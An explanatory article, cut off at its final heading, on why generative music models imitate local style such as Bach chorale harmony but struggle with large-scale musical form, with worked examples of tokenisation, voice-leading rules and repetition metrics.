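# Why generative music models master local style but struggle with large-scale form

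## What is musical form, and how do models generate music?

Generative music models are computer programs that produce new music after training on large collections of existing music. Some produce notes, as in a written score, and others produce finished audio, often with singing. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) places the turning point for audio in early 2023, when several systems that turn a text description into music appeared within months of each other. By 2026, commercial and open systems could produce whole songs with lyrics, verses and choruses.

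Suppose a model continues a few bars of ragtime piano. Ten seconds of the result may sound authentic because the syncopation holds, the chords fit the style, and the left hand keeps its pattern. The model needs only the last few bars to do this. A three-minute piece that must return to its opening is harder. The model has to leave the opening melody for contrasting material, bring the melody back a minute or two later so that listeners recognise it, and then end the piece. Models learned to sustain a style for ten seconds years before they could organise three minutes with any reliability. Why did the first skill come so much earlier, and how large is the gap now?

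Local texture, or local style, is what a listener can hear within a few seconds or bars: harmony, rhythm, timbre, and voice-leading (how each melodic line moves from chord to chord). Large-scale form is how the sections of a whole piece are ordered, repeated, varied and contrasted.

### Motif, phrase, section, form

Music theorists describe form as small units nested inside larger ones. The smallest is the motif (motive), which Peterson, in *Foundational Concepts for Phrase-Level Forms*, compares to a snippet of melody. The four notes that open Beethoven's Fifth Symphony are the standard example. Motifs combine into a phrase, a relatively complete musical thought with a beginning, a middle and an end. Most phrases in tonal music close with a cadence, a melodic and harmonic arrival that works rather like punctuation.

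Phrases combine into sections. In pop and rock, a section lasts 8 to 24 bars and contains two to four phrases, according to Hughes and Lavengood's *Introduction to Form in Popular Music*. Several simultaneous changes usually mark the boundary between sections. When U2's "Pride (In the Name of Love)" moves from verse to chorus at 2:42, a drum fill ends the verse, the music gets louder, a second guitar joins, the lead voice moves higher and backing singers enter. These cues are all local, so a model could reproduce every one and still generate a chorus unrelated to the previous one.

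Bon Jovi's "Livin' on a Prayer," the model case in Hughes and Lavengood's *Verse-Chorus Form*, shows how the sections fit together. Each verse has new words and carries the story forward. The chorus keeps the same words, including the title, and is more musically intense. A short prechorus between them builds energy. After a long introduction, the song goes through this cycle once and starts it again at 1:54. At 3:00, a guitar solo replaces the verse and serves as the bridge, a contrasting section that normally appears once, late in the song. The song ends with repeated choruses and a fade-out.

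Musicians abbreviate such plans by giving each distinct section a letter. With A for the verse, B for the chorus and C for the bridge, a common pop plan is ABABCB. *Common Forms 1*, a tutorial from the music software maker Ableton, gives "Royals" by Lorde as an exact example. In the older scheme AABA, A is the main section, which usually holds the title line, and B is the bridge. Hughes and Lavengood's *AABA Form and Strophic Form* uses the Beatles' "I Want to Hold Your Hand" as an example, where two A sections lead to a bridge at 0:52 and A returns at 1:11. The bridge leaves out the main tune for nineteen seconds, and the listener comes to expect its return.

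Classical forms require more than sections in the right order. A sonata movement presents two themes in different keys, passes through an unstable stretch called the development, and then restates both themes, with the second moved into the home key. Jarvis explains in *Sonata Form* that this change of key usually forces the composer to rewrite the music between the themes, so the return cannot simply copy the opening.

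In a fugue, one voice states a short theme, called the subject, and the other voices take it up in turn, beginning with an answer in the dominant key, a fifth higher. Episodes separate the later entries. University of Puget Sound's *Fugue Analysis* explains that these episodes break the subject into fragments and develop them. LibreTexts' *Fugue* describes the tonal plan, in which the subject enters in related keys and then returns to the opening key for its final entry.

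### Three meanings of "structure"

Researchers who write that a model "captures structure" may mean quite different things. The easiest to define is exact repetition, where the same notes come back, as in a folk dance with a repeat sign. A program can detect it by matching one stretch of notes against another.

In varied repetition, material returns changed but recognisable. Peterson lists the usual changes to a motif: longer or shorter notes, a contour turned upside down or played backwards, wider or narrower intervals, a shift to another beat, and added ornaments. Moving a theme to a new key is also varied repetition. To detect varied repetition, a program needs a rule for how much material can change and still count as the same, and any such rule is open to dispute.

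Styles rely on these two kinds of repetition to different degrees. *Symmetric Structure and Motivic Transformation in Melodies, Phrases, and Themes* (2026) measured how widely composers spread each motif across transformed versions. Dances had the lowest median spread, 0.23 compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for other kinds of piece, which fits their reliance on literal repeats. Contrapuntal pieces, which restate their material in other keys, were among the highest. The difference is modest, and a piece's composer explained more of the variation than its form did.

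The third meaning is development towards a goal, where each event matters because of what it leads to. UCSB's *Music 160A* course notes include this in their definition of a section, as phrases ordered to give a sense of purposeful motion towards a final cadence. Mozart's A minor piano sonata, K. 310, which Jarvis analyses, is an example. The second theme enters in C major at bar 23 and heads for a cadence that will confirm the new key. Mozart prepares that cadence at bar 35 and again at bar 40, but avoids it both times and completes it only at bar 45. The development then moves through other keys until the opening theme returns at bar 80, and the second theme follows in A minor. Comparing any two passages of this movement would show that they resemble each other, but not why the cadence at bar 45 feels earned after the two avoided ones.

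Pop songs also build toward points of arrival. *Teleology in Verse–Prechorus–Chorus Form, 1965–2020* describes how songs from the 1960s to the 1980s typically placed the home harmony in the verse, left it in the prechorus and returned to it at the start of the chorus. From the 1990s on, artists increasingly used instrumental texture and vocal delivery to create the same sense of arrival. A generated song could therefore have its verses and choruses in the right places and still lack the buildup that makes the chorus feel like an arrival.

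### How models generate music

Models work with music as either symbols or audio. Symbolic music is written as notes in a score, in MIDI (a digital record of which keys are pressed and when) or in ABC notation, which spells out tunes in plain text. Audio is the sound itself, stored as tens of thousands of numbers per second. Symbolic files are compact and make musical form easy to inspect, but they leave out the singer's voice and the sound of the instruments.

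Most models treat music as a sequence of tokens. A token is one item that the model reads or predicts, such as a note event or a code for a slice of audio. *How Far Back Should a Transformer Look?* (Fathi, 2026) uses an especially simple scheme for symbolic music, in which one token for each quarter of a beat records the highest note sounding. A four-beat bar then takes 16 tokens.

To turn audio into tokens, a model needs a codec, a network that compresses sound into a short sequence of codes and turns the codes back into sound. Modrzejewski and colleagues give the figures for MusicGen, a widely used open model from 2023. Its codec splits each second into 50 frames and represents each frame with four tokens, each of which can take any of 2,048 values. That makes 200 tokens a second, and 36,000 for a three-minute song. At 120 beats a minute, a chorus that returns after one minute is 480 tokens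 away in Fathi's scheme and 12,000 away in MusicGen's, though the musical distance is the same.

At each step, an autoregressive model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far, draws one, and adds it to the sequence. MusicGen predicts several tokens in each step to save time, but the principle is the same. An autoregressive model never revises a token once it has drawn it, and the procedure doesn't require a plan for where the piece will end.

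The context window is the stretch of earlier tokens that a model can use to predict the next one. MusicGen's window covers 30 seconds, and the model makes longer pieces by sliding that window forward. It then cannot use music from a minute ago unless some trace of it remains in the last 30 seconds. A window long enough to include an earlier passage makes it possible for the model to repeat that passage exactly, but does not guarantee that it will.

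Developers train autoregressive models to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the average surprise of the true next token under the model's predictions. For a sequence of *N* tokens the loss in bits is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

If the model gave the true token a probability of one half, that token adds 1 bit to the loss; at one eighth, it adds 3 bits. Every token has the same weight, whether it is a passing note or the first note of a returning theme.

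Fathi trained a separate small model at each of six context lengths, from 6 tokens to 336 (21 bars of four beats), and scored them all on the same notes. On the Nottingham collection of folk tunes, the longest context cut the loss by 0.986 bits per token, or 71%. The loss fell from roughly 1.4 bits to 0.4, equivalent to narrowing the choice from 2.6 equally likely notes to 1.3. Most of the gain came from exact repetition. A crude rule that copies earlier passages recovered 94% of the gain, and overwriting the earlier passage removed it. On classical music, the same extension of context cut the loss by only 9% for recorded piano performances and 18% for a set of solo and chamber scores, and most of that gain came within the first 96 tokens. The folk figures partly reflect how the files were prepared, since the software writes out every repeat sign note for note, and the models had only the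 top line. Even so, the experiment shows that the benefit of a long context depends strongly on the kind of structure the music contains.

Another method, latent diffusion, uses an autoencoder (the counterpart of a codec) to compress a whole clip into a grid of continuous numbers called a latent. In training, a network receives latents with random noise mixed in and learns to predict the noise. To generate music, the system starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until a clean latent remains, which a decoder turns into sound. Each step updates the entire clip, so the model can adjust the opening and the ending to fit each other. Longer pieces don't need more steps, but each step takes more computation. Many recent song generators use an autoregressive model for the outline and a diffusion model for the sound.

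### A gap that narrowed unevenly

In *Motifs, Phrases, and Beyond* (2024), Bhandari and Colton reviewed work on symbolic music from 2007 to 2023. They found clear progress on motifs and repetition, but developing themes across a long composition remained difficult. One model they discuss, Theme Transformer, composes around a given theme. It brought the theme back more often than earlier models did, but was weak at varying it.

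Later models vary their material more convincingly. Bradshaw, Spangher and colleagues (2025), in *The Ghost in the Keys*, connected Aria, a model that composes piano music one note at a time, to a player piano and let it continue what a pianist had started. Given a phrase from Rachmaninoff's Second Piano Concerto, Aria carried its arc through several keys. Given a newly composed Spanish-style melody, it repeated the tune, played a long interlude and brought the tune back, an AABA plan that nobody had specified. These are the developers' own readings of a three-minute video that covers eight prompts, so they show that the model can do this over a short span, but not how often it does.

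Even plain repetition is harder in some patterns than in others. *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?* (2026) tested a language model that had been fine-tuned on examples to write music to a given scheme. The model met every requirement in 74% of AABA requests and 77% of AABB requests, but in only 33% of ABAB requests, where 26 of 43 outputs consisted of the same unit four times in a row. Of these schemes, only ABAB requires the model to return to both units after leaving them. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the ABAB figure to 79%, so this weakness shrank quickly once training targeted it.

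Development towards a goal has been the slowest to improve and is also the hardest to check. *BEAT* (2026), for example, introduces the unique beat ratio, the share of beats so far that do not repeat an earlier beat. Over 120 beats of piano continuation, a rival system based on ABC notation repeated itself too much, with ratios 7 to 11% below those of real music, while BEAT's own model stayed close to the real balance. The ratio is useful for measuring repetition, but it can't show whether a piece develops towards a goal, because randomly shuffling the beats of a Mozart sonata would not change its final value.

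## Why can models imitate the style of a Bach chorale?

A chorale is a hymn for four voices: soprano, alto, tenor and bass. The soprano sings the tune, usually one that Lutheran congregations already knew, and Bach composed the three voices below it. One standard edition contains 389 of his settings. Most last about a minute, the voices mostly change notes together, and a fermata (pause sign) marks the end of each phrase. By 2017 neural networks could write chorales that many listeners took for Bach's. Chorales follow strict rules, and each rule concerns notes that are close together. That closeness seems to explain the networks' success better than the strictness of the rules does.

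### A rule that spans two chords

The best-known rule of voice-leading forbids parallel fifths. If two voices are a perfect fifth apart (seven semitones), they may not both move and land a fifth apart again, because they then lose their independence as melodies. Number the notes by semitone, with middle C as 60. Suppose the bass sings C (48) and the tenor G (55), and the next chord is D minor. If the bass rises to D (50) and the tenor to A (57), the gap is seven semitones both times and the setting breaks the rule. If the tenor falls to F (53) instead, the gap shrinks to three and the passage is correct. For an upper voice *u* and a lower voice *l* that both move between chord *t* and chord *t*+1, the error occurs when

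$$(u_t - l_t) \bmod 12 = 7 \quad\text{and}\quad (u_{t+1} - l_{t+1}) \bmod 12 = 7.$$

The "mod 12" makes a fifth plus an octave count as a fifth. The test uses only four numbers, so nothing earlier in the piece can change its result.

A model therefore needs very little context to obey the rule. *Automatic Stylistic Composition of Bach Chorales with Deep LSTM*, by Liang, Gotham and colleagues, describes BachBot, a system that divides a score into sixteenth notes. For each sixteenth note, it writes five tokens: the soprano, alto, tenor and bass notes, then a separator. When it reaches a bass note, the current tenor note is one token back, the previous bass note is five back and the previous tenor note is six back. A fermata marker in between adds one token to the distance.

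In *Harmonic Representations in Symbolic Music Transformers are Localized and Controllable*, Silberschein, Wei and Rott Shaham (2026) tested Aria, the piano model from the player-piano experiment, on cadences from Bach's chorales without further training. They cut each major-key chorale just before the home chord and let Aria continue. It went to the home chord 87.5% of the time, but only 51.4% of the time when they lowered one note of the preceding chord by a semitone. The preceding chord therefore has a large effect. About half the continuations still went home, so the earlier music, which establishes the key, also matters.

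### Three systems and their listening tests

BachBot composes from left to right using an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence step by step and keeps a running memory. Its developers gave it no harmonic theory, yet in an informal inspection they found one unit that responded to the dominant seventh, the chord that most strongly points to the home key.

Hadjeres, Pachet and Nielsen (2016) built *DeepBach*, which starts from random notes, then picks one voice at one moment, redraws that note based on the notes around it, and repeats this many times. The surrounding notes it uses span 16 sixteenth notes, or one four-beat bar, in each direction. They justified this narrow window by observing that Bach chorales "do not exhibit clear long-term dependencies".

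*Counterpoint by Convolution* (Huang, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2019) describes Coconet, a model first presented in 2017 that also composes by rewriting. Its developers trained it to restore erased notes in eight-bar excerpts, and it generates music by repeatedly erasing part of a score and filling the gaps. Coconet is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position. They chose this design because of "the locality of contrapuntal rules".

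| System | What the model received | What listeners judged | Size of test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepBach | Bach's melody, length, phrase ends | One 12-second extract at a time: Bach or computer? | 1,272 listeners | About 50% voted "Bach" |
| BachBot, free composition | A start marker only | Pairs of whole pieces: which is Bach's? | 874 answers | 51% correct |
| BachBot, harmonisation | Bach's melody | Same | Part of the same test, 2,336 listeners in all | 65% correct |
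| BachBot, melody only | Bach's three lower voices | Same | Same | 82% correct |
| Coconet | An empty eight-bar score | Pairs of 34-second extracts: which is more Bach-like? | 96 ratings | No significant difference from Bach |

DeepBach's extracts received 50% "Bach" votes, but listeners heard one extract at a time, so this doesn't mean they were guessing. The figure has to be compared with the share of "Bach" votes that real Bach received, and listeners with more musical training were better at telling the two apart. Every extract also kept Bach's own melody. Coconet was tested on only four samples per source, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove much.

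BachBot's free compositions are the best evidence that models can imitate Bach's chorale style. They were complete pieces, and the model chose the melody and the ending itself. Listeners heard each one paired with a real chorale, and self-described experts picked out the real one 61% of the time. The task was hard, though, because the two pieces in each pair were unrelated.

### Where the imitation breaks down

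Listening tests give a verdict without a diagnosis. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Bach or Mock?*, built a grading function that compares a chorale with Bach's chorales feature by feature:

$$g(c) = \sum_{f} w_f \, W\!\left(P_c^f,\, P_{\text{Bach}}^f\right).$$

Here $P_c^f$ is the distribution of feature *f* in chorale *c*, and *W* is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least effort needed to reshape one histogram into another. Lower grades are better. The nine features are scale degrees, note lengths, chord types, the melodic intervals in each of the four voices, parallel errors, and the lengths of repeated passages. Every weight is 1 except the one on parallel errors, which grows with the chorale's error rate relative to Bach's.

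A Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, was trained on 351 of Bach's chorales and then generated its own. Bach's chorales received a median grade of 4.91 and the model's received 8.94, where lower is better. Their grades for note lengths were nearly equal, at 0.23 for Bach and 0.26 for the model. The median for parallel errors was 0.0 for Bach and 2.16 for the model, a gap about half as large as the one between the overall grades.

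So the largest weakness was in a rule that spans only two chords. A model can learn a rule when the relevant notes are in its context, but if it draws notes at random from its predictions, it will still occasionally break the rule. Suppose the forbidden notes keep a combined probability of 1% at each chord change. This adds less than 0.02 bits per chord change to the training loss, but 45% of chorales with 60 chord changes will break the rule at least once.

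Fang and colleagues also asked 36 people to each pick out the real Bach in three pairs of complete chorales. The grading function was right on 92.6% of the pairs. The five experts were right on 86.7%, or 13 of their 15 answers. That is a small sample, but the rate is far above the 61% that experts achieved with BachBot. Whether a machine-made chorale passes for Bach clearly depends on the system and the listener. The grading function is barely sensitive to form, since reordering a chorale's phrases would change its features only where the phrases join.

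Later work mostly confirmed the result and corrected the errors. *JS Fake Chorales* (2021) trained a model on 344 pieces by Bach and used it to generate 500 new ones. *Subjective Evaluation of Deep Learning Models for Symbolic Music Composition* (2022) surveyed listeners on several systems and found that specialised ones generally did better, with DeepBach best overall. Szelogowski (2024) added rule-based correction after a Transformer had written the four parts, and reported that listeners largely could not distinguish the results from human work. Such correction suits chorales because a program can find every parallel fifth by checking adjacent chords.

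### What the task hands to the model

In harmonisation, the model is given the melody, which already determines most of the form, including how many phrases there are, where each one ends, and whether an earlier phrase returns. DeepBach is also given the fermatas, which mark where the cadences go. MiniBach, a teaching example in *From Artificial Neural Networks to Deep Learning for Music Generation* (2020), takes a four-bar melody and returns the other three voices, so the length is fixed in advance. *Baroque Forecasting* (Dirst and Weigend, 1993) distinguishes harmonising, where the melody is given, from continuing a piece, where the program must invent every part.

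BachBot could imitate Bach's style without being given a melody. In its listening test, people identified its harmonisations of given melodies as machine-made more often than its free compositions. Liang and colleagues suggest this is because BachBot, when harmonising, picked the likeliest note at each step without looking ahead to the melody notes still to come. They add that listeners may prefer a piece that comes entirely from one source to a mixture of Bach and machine. The comparisons also differed, because listeners heard each harmonisation alongside Bach's own setting of the same tune. The test therefore can't show that a given melody is a handicap.

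BachBot still had the advantage that chorales are short, with only a handful of phrases that each end at a cadence. Its training data marked fermatas with a separate token, which Liang and colleagues found gave the generated music more realistic phrase lengths. A model that can write one convincing phrase and close it can probably produce a chorale by writing about six of them, and a listener who doesn't know the tune has little reason to object to the order of the phrases.

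### Do strict rules make it easy?

In 1988 Kemal Ebcioğlu built an expert system that harmonised chorales using some 300 hand-written rules. Hadjeres and colleagues quote his own judgement that the results did not sound like Bach, apart from occasional patterns and cadence formulas. DeepBach, a neural network given no rules, sounded like Bach to about half the listeners who voted, even though it wrote parallel octaves, which the rules of chorale harmony forbid. Following the rules is evidently not the same as sounding like Bach, which neural networks learned to do from examples.

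Strict rules can be very hard for models to follow without many examples. In twelve-tone music, the composer puts all twelve notes of the octave in a fixed order, the row, and derives the piece from that row and its transformations. *Verifier-Guided Twelve-Tone Composition* (2026) tested four language models on 40 twelve-tone exercises, from 8 to 64 bars long and for one to four voices. The models' raw output passed the paper's audit 13.3% of the time. Adding a program that checked the notes and repaired errors raised the figure to 48.1%. The explicit rules helped mainly because software could check them.

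Recognising a style also differs from checking its rules. *Can LLMs understand LilyPond?* (Spanio, Torabi and colleagues, 2026) tested four open language models on scores written as text. The models chose the right genre from four options 79 to 96% of the time, but they counted the bars correctly in at most 3% of scores and almost never located deliberate errors, such as a note outside the key. These were fairly small models that had to answer without reasoning first, so the strongest systems of 2026 may do much better.

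Chorales are short, and their notes depend mainly on nearby notes, so it is hard to tell which property helps models imitate them. A window of one bar on either side of each note was enough for DeepBach, but its listeners heard only 12 seconds, too little to reveal what such a window misses. Separating the two effects would require music with equally strict counterpoint but dependencies that span much longer passages.

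### The fugue as a contrast

Composers must avoid parallel fifths in a fugue, as in a chorale, but they must also keep bringing back the fugue's subject, often transformed. Dirst and Weigend point out that when the subject enters in a new key, some of its intervals may need small changes to fit the key of the piece.

Contrapunctus XIV, the unfinished last fugue of Bach's *The Art of Fugue*, has three large sections, each with its own theme. The manuscript breaks off in bar 239, just after Bach first combines all three. In BachBot's encoding, those 239 bars would take about 19,000 tokens, while a parallel fifth takes only six. A model would not always have to look back that far, because it could copy the opening theme from a more recent entry. It is harder to write an opening theme that will fit with themes that arrive much later, because an autoregressive model has to commit to it in the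 first few bars. Coconet can rewrite earlier notes, so it could in principle go back and adjust the theme, but it learned from excerpts of eight bars.

Neural work on counterpoint has mostly addressed smaller tasks. *Modeling Baroque Two-Part Counterpoint with Neural Machine Translation* (2020), for instance, treats one part as a text to translate into the other, so the model again starts from finished music. As of late 2026, there seems to be no published test of a neural system on complete fugues, so the claim that fugues would be harder is based only on what the form demands.

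Such a test would also be hard to score, because human musicians who have completed Contrapunctus XIV disagree even about its length. One added four bars, while another produced a fugue of 381 bars in four sections. *An Information-Theoretical Method for Comparing Completions of Contrapunctus XIV* (Paz, Knights and colleagues, 2023) counts several dozen completions over the past century and reports that performers have not settled on any of them.

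## How does the form of generated scores compare with that of human music?

Form is easier to measure in pop songs than in fugues, because whole phrases return almost note for note and a program can find them. The comparison has to start with human songs, because without knowing how much they repeat, nobody can say whether a generated song that repeated two thirds of its material would be repeating too much or too little.

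### How much of a pop song is new?

Dai, Yu and Dannenberg (2022), in *What Is Missing in Deep Music Generation?*, analysed POP909, a collection of 909 Chinese pop songs in MIDI, and 348 American songs from 1580 to 1924, keeping only songs in four-four time. In 79% of the POP909 songs, new material takes up 15 to 35% of the duration and the rest is repetition. A four-minute song in that range has 36 to 84 seconds of new music.

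Songwriters spread new material unevenly. More than half of the phrases repeat immediately, and almost all come back within a quarter of the song. Repetition is rare in the first tenth, then rises steeply, and drops about a quarter of the way through, where many songs introduce something new. In the second half, nearly everything repeats or varies the first half, though a little new material often appears near the end.

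Smaller patterns repeat inside the phrases. Dai and colleagues cut each melody into half-bar units and counted the different unit rhythms in each phrase. They compared these phrases with artificial ones built by drawing units at random from the whole collection. The real phrases had fewer different rhythms and fewer that occurred only once. In the American songs, 7% of phrases have the same rhythm in every bar, and another 28% follow a plan such as *abab* or *aba*.

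Each song also has its own vocabulary. Dai and colleagues showed this with a variable-order Markov model, which predicts the next pitch from the few pitches before it and uses a shorter sequence when it has too little data for a longer one. They trained one version on many other songs and one on the rest of the same song. To keep the single-song version from merely copying, they removed duplicated and similar phrases from its training data and tested it only on the first eight notes of each phrase. Predictions were most accurate when the single-song version had 70% of the weight and the other version had 30%, even though the single-song version had much less training data.

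Notes also vary with their position in the form. For the model trained on other songs, the first notes of a section are the hardest to predict, at over 3.5 bits each, compared with about 3.2 for other phrase openings and 2.6 for notes in the middle of a phrase. A value of 3.5 bits is equivalent to choosing among eleven equally likely notes, and 2.6 bits to choosing among six. Phrases that end a section also close on different chords from other phrases. Dai and colleagues take this as an argument against generating a few phrases and pasting them into an AABA template, because the notes of a pasted phrase would not suit its position.

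### From the blues to a minute of piano

*Learning The Long-Term Structure of the Blues* (Eck and Schmidhuber, 2002) reports in its abstract that music composed by earlier neural networks lacked large-scale form. Those networks learned which notes tend to follow which, and sometimes whole phrases, but could not use a complete form to guide what they composed. The paper's own network, an LSTM, learned a form of blues and kept to it however long it played.

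The blues was an easy test. One chord cycle, usually twelve bars long, repeats from beginning to end, so the network only had to keep track of its place in the cycle. It never had to move to contrasting material and then return to an earlier section.

*Music Transformer* (Huang, Vaswani and colleagues, 2018) replaced the running memory with attention, which lets a model use any earlier token directly when it predicts the next one. The model also learned how much the distance between two tokens matters, which suits music because motifs tend to return at regular distances. The existing method for this needed 8.5 gigabytes of memory per layer on a sequence of 2,048 tokens. *Music Transformer* cut that to 4.2 megabytes, so it could train on about a minute of piano playing at a time, compared with about 15 seconds of the same recordings for LSTMs.

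"Music Transformer: Generating Music with Long-Term Structure" compares how three models continue the opening motif of Chopin's Étude Op. 10 No. 5. The LSTM used the motif at first but soon drifted to other material. A Transformer without explicit information about the distances between tokens repeated the motif rather mechanically, and its output deteriorated beyond the length of its training sequences. Music Transformer built phrases by repeating and varying the motif, and stayed coherent beyond its training length. The comparison shows repetition and variation only at the level of the motif, and it relies on a handful of examples that the model's developers interpreted themselves.

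The listening test in the Music Transformer paper used excerpts too short to compare form. In 30 comparisons with real performances, listeners preferred the model's music 11 times and the real music 15 times, with 4 ties, which is not a significant difference. But the continuations lasted only 10 to 15 seconds, and Huang and colleagues attribute the near-tie to this short length, adding that real music "is definitely still better".

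Dai and colleagues later applied the same design to whole pop songs. They trained a Music Transformer on 80% of POP909, gave it the first two to six bars of songs it had not seen, and let it continue. They found no repetition comparable to the repeated phrases of real songs, either by listening or with their phrase-finding program. The program accepts approximate matches, so the search covered the milder kinds of varied repetition as well as exact repetition.

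The model's melodies also used more distinct rhythms than real songs of the same length, and more rhythms that occurred only once. Dai and colleagues suspect that listeners hear these one-off patterns as mistakes. The pitches, however, became too predictable towards the end. In real songs the surprise per note stays above one bit almost throughout and rises about a fifth of the way in, probably because contrasting material enters there. In the generated songs it averaged less than one bit over the last 30%.

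A separate test covered a variational autoencoder, which decodes short lists of numbers into music. It writes only four or eight bars at a time, about one phrase, so the test measured form within the phrase. In POP909, 35% of phrases end on the tonic, the home note of the key, while the tonic appears about 20% of the time at other positions. In the autoencoder's phrases, the figure was 20 to 21% at every position. Its notes were plausible, but its melodies didn't move towards a close. This is the study's closest measure of motion towards a goal, and it covers only a single phrase.

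One limit on these results is the small training set. It was 80 per cent of POP909, at most 727 songs, which is very few by later standards. The same network might have learned to repeat its phrases from a larger collection.

### Scoring repetition in an eight-bar tune

Counting phrases works when a program can find them. A more general tool is the self-similarity matrix, a table that compares every moment of a piece with every other. *Barwise Music Structure Analysis with the Correlation Block-Matching Segmentation Algorithm* (2023) describes a version that turns each bar into a list of numbers. The cell in row *i* and column *j* holds the similarity between bars *i* and *j*. Every bar is identical to itself, so the main diagonal is all ones.

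Take an eight-bar tune in AABA form with two bars to a section. The A section consists of bars *a* and *b*, and the B section of bars *c* and *d*. Write 1 where two bars match exactly and 0 where they don't:

| | 1 (*a*) | 2 (*b*) | 3 (*a*) | 4 (*b*) | 5 (*c*) | 6 (*d*) | 7 (*a*) | 8 (*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 (*a*)** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **2 (*b*)** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
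| **3 (*a*)** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **4 (*b*)** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **5 (*c*)** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **6 (*d*)** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **7 (*a*)** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **8 (*b*)** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Repeated sections appear as diagonal stripes off the main diagonal. Rows 1 and 2 have one stripe in columns 3 and 4, where A repeats immediately, and another in columns 7 and 8, where A returns after the bridge. The rows for bars 5 and 6 have ones only on the main diagonal, because B never returns. If every bar were the same, the ones would fill a solid block.

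The next step turns the stripes into a number. Pick a segment *m* bars long that occurs *k* times, without overlaps, in a tune of *N* bars. Its fitness combines two quantities. One is the share of its occurrences that are repeats, *s* = (*k* − 1)/*k*. The other is the share of the tune that those repeats cover, *c* = (*k* − 1)*m*/*N*. Fitness is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{fitness} = \frac{2sc}{s+c}.$$

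For the A section, *k* is 3, *m* is 2 and *N* is 8, so *s* is 0.67, *c* is 0.5 and the fitness is 0.57. Bar *a* alone also occurs three times but covers less of the tune, so it has a fitness of 0.36. The B section has a fitness of 0. Programs that analyse real music also combine *s* and *c*, but the calculation is longer because they have to allow for partial matches and small changes of tempo.

A fitness scape plot shows this value for every possible segment, arranged by the segment's length and its position. Wu and Yang (2020), in *The Jazz Transformer on the Front Line*, reduced the plot to what they call a structureness indicator, the highest fitness among all segments whose length falls between *l* and *u* seconds:

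$$SI_l^u = \max_{\substack{l \le i \le u \\ 1 \le j \le N}} s_{ij},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the fitness of the segment of length *i* centred on second *j*. They used three ranges: 3 to 8 seconds, 8 to 15 seconds, and 15 seconds or more. At 120 beats a minute, the toy tune's A section lasts four seconds. The tune therefore scores 0.57 on the short range and 0 on the other two, although its form is complete. With eight bars to a section, A would last 16 seconds and the 0.57 would appear on the long range.

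Small changes to the toy tune show which of the three meanings of structure the indicator captures.

| Tune | Bars | Best fitness of a two-bar segment |
|---|---|---|
| AABA | *a b a b c d a b* | 0.57 |
| AAAB, contrast at the end | *a b a b a b c d* | 0.57 |
| AABA, last A in a new key | *a b a b c d a′ b′* | 0.33 |
| One bar, eight times | *a a a a a a a a* | 0.75 |
| No repeats | *a b c d e f g h* | 0 |

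The indicator measures exact or nearly exact repetition. Moving the last A to a new key, a simple form of varied repetition, lowers the tune's score by almost half unless the program also tries transposed versions. A dance with literal repeats should therefore score higher than a fugue. The indicator does not measure development. Moving the contrasting section to the end, so that nothing returns after it, leaves the score at 0.57.

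The dullest tune in the table has the highest score, so a score is useful only when compared with that of comparable human music. Some generated pieces score above the human value and others below it. Dai and colleagues found phrases that never returned. The system based on ABC notation in the *BEAT* experiment repeated its beats too often, and the fine-tuned language model in *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?* responded to most requests for an ABAB tune by repeating one unit four times.

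### Jazz solos at three time scales

Wu and Yang made that comparison for jazz with their Jazz Transformer, which they trained on 409 human solos, each stored as a melody with its chords. They trained one version on the notes, chords and timing alone. Another version also received labels from human annotations that marked where each phrase, short musical idea and section began. The section labels included letters, so they showed when a second A section was starting. Wu and Yang generated 50 pieces of 32 bars with each version and compared them with the human solos.

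| Length of repeated segment | Model without labels | Model with labels | Human solos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–8 seconds | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 8–15 seconds | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 15 seconds or more | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.35 |

Human solos repeat themselves about equally strongly at the short, middle and long scales. The labelled model's repetition score was 75% of the human value at the short scale, 50% at the middle one and 34% at the long one. The labels improved short-range repetition but not long-range repetition, where the unlabelled model scored slightly higher. When Wu and Yang trained the labelled model further, lowering its training loss from 0.25 to 0.10, its long-range score fell from 0.12 to 0.11.

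The chords probably explain much of the gap. Jazz soloists usually improvise over a repeating chord cycle, but the model kept generating new progressions. In the human solos, 40% of three-chord sequences were unique within the piece, against 73% in the labelled model's pieces. The generated pieces also had less room for repeats of 15 seconds or more, because 32 bars at 120 beats a minute last 64 seconds, while human solos in the collection average about 100 seconds.

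In a blind test, 59 people heard four one-minute pieces, two by the labelled model and two by humans, and rated them out of five. The human pieces scored significantly higher on all four questions, including one about recurring ideas and coherent sections. Wu and Yang also compared the generated piece that listeners had rated highest for structure, at 3.14, with a human piece of equal length rated 3.54. The generated piece had almost no repeats longer than 10 seconds, while the human one had repeats of 20 to 30 seconds. In this single pair, a very large difference in measured repetition corresponded to a 0.4-point difference in listeners' ratings for structure.

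Later researchers used the same indicator and found the same weakness, though it was smaller. *Do we need more complex representations for structure?* (2024) tested a more explicit way of writing note durations. On jazz, the long-range score rose by 23%, from 0.16–0.19 to 0.20–0.24, while the short-range score barely changed. The long-range score was still well below the 0.35 that Wu and Yang measured in human solos, though the experiments differ enough that the figures are only roughly comparable.

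The position of the repeats matters as well as their strength. *Practical and Reproducible Symbolic Music Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) drew scape plots for human pieces and for 12 samples from each of three GPT-2-based models. The human plots looked unlike those of any model. The simplest model concentrated its repeats in the last half of the piece and ignored the opening it had been given to continue. Measuring only the maximum repeat strength at each time scale would hide this, because a model can score well by looping its own late material without returning to the start.

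### Longer scores and larger collections

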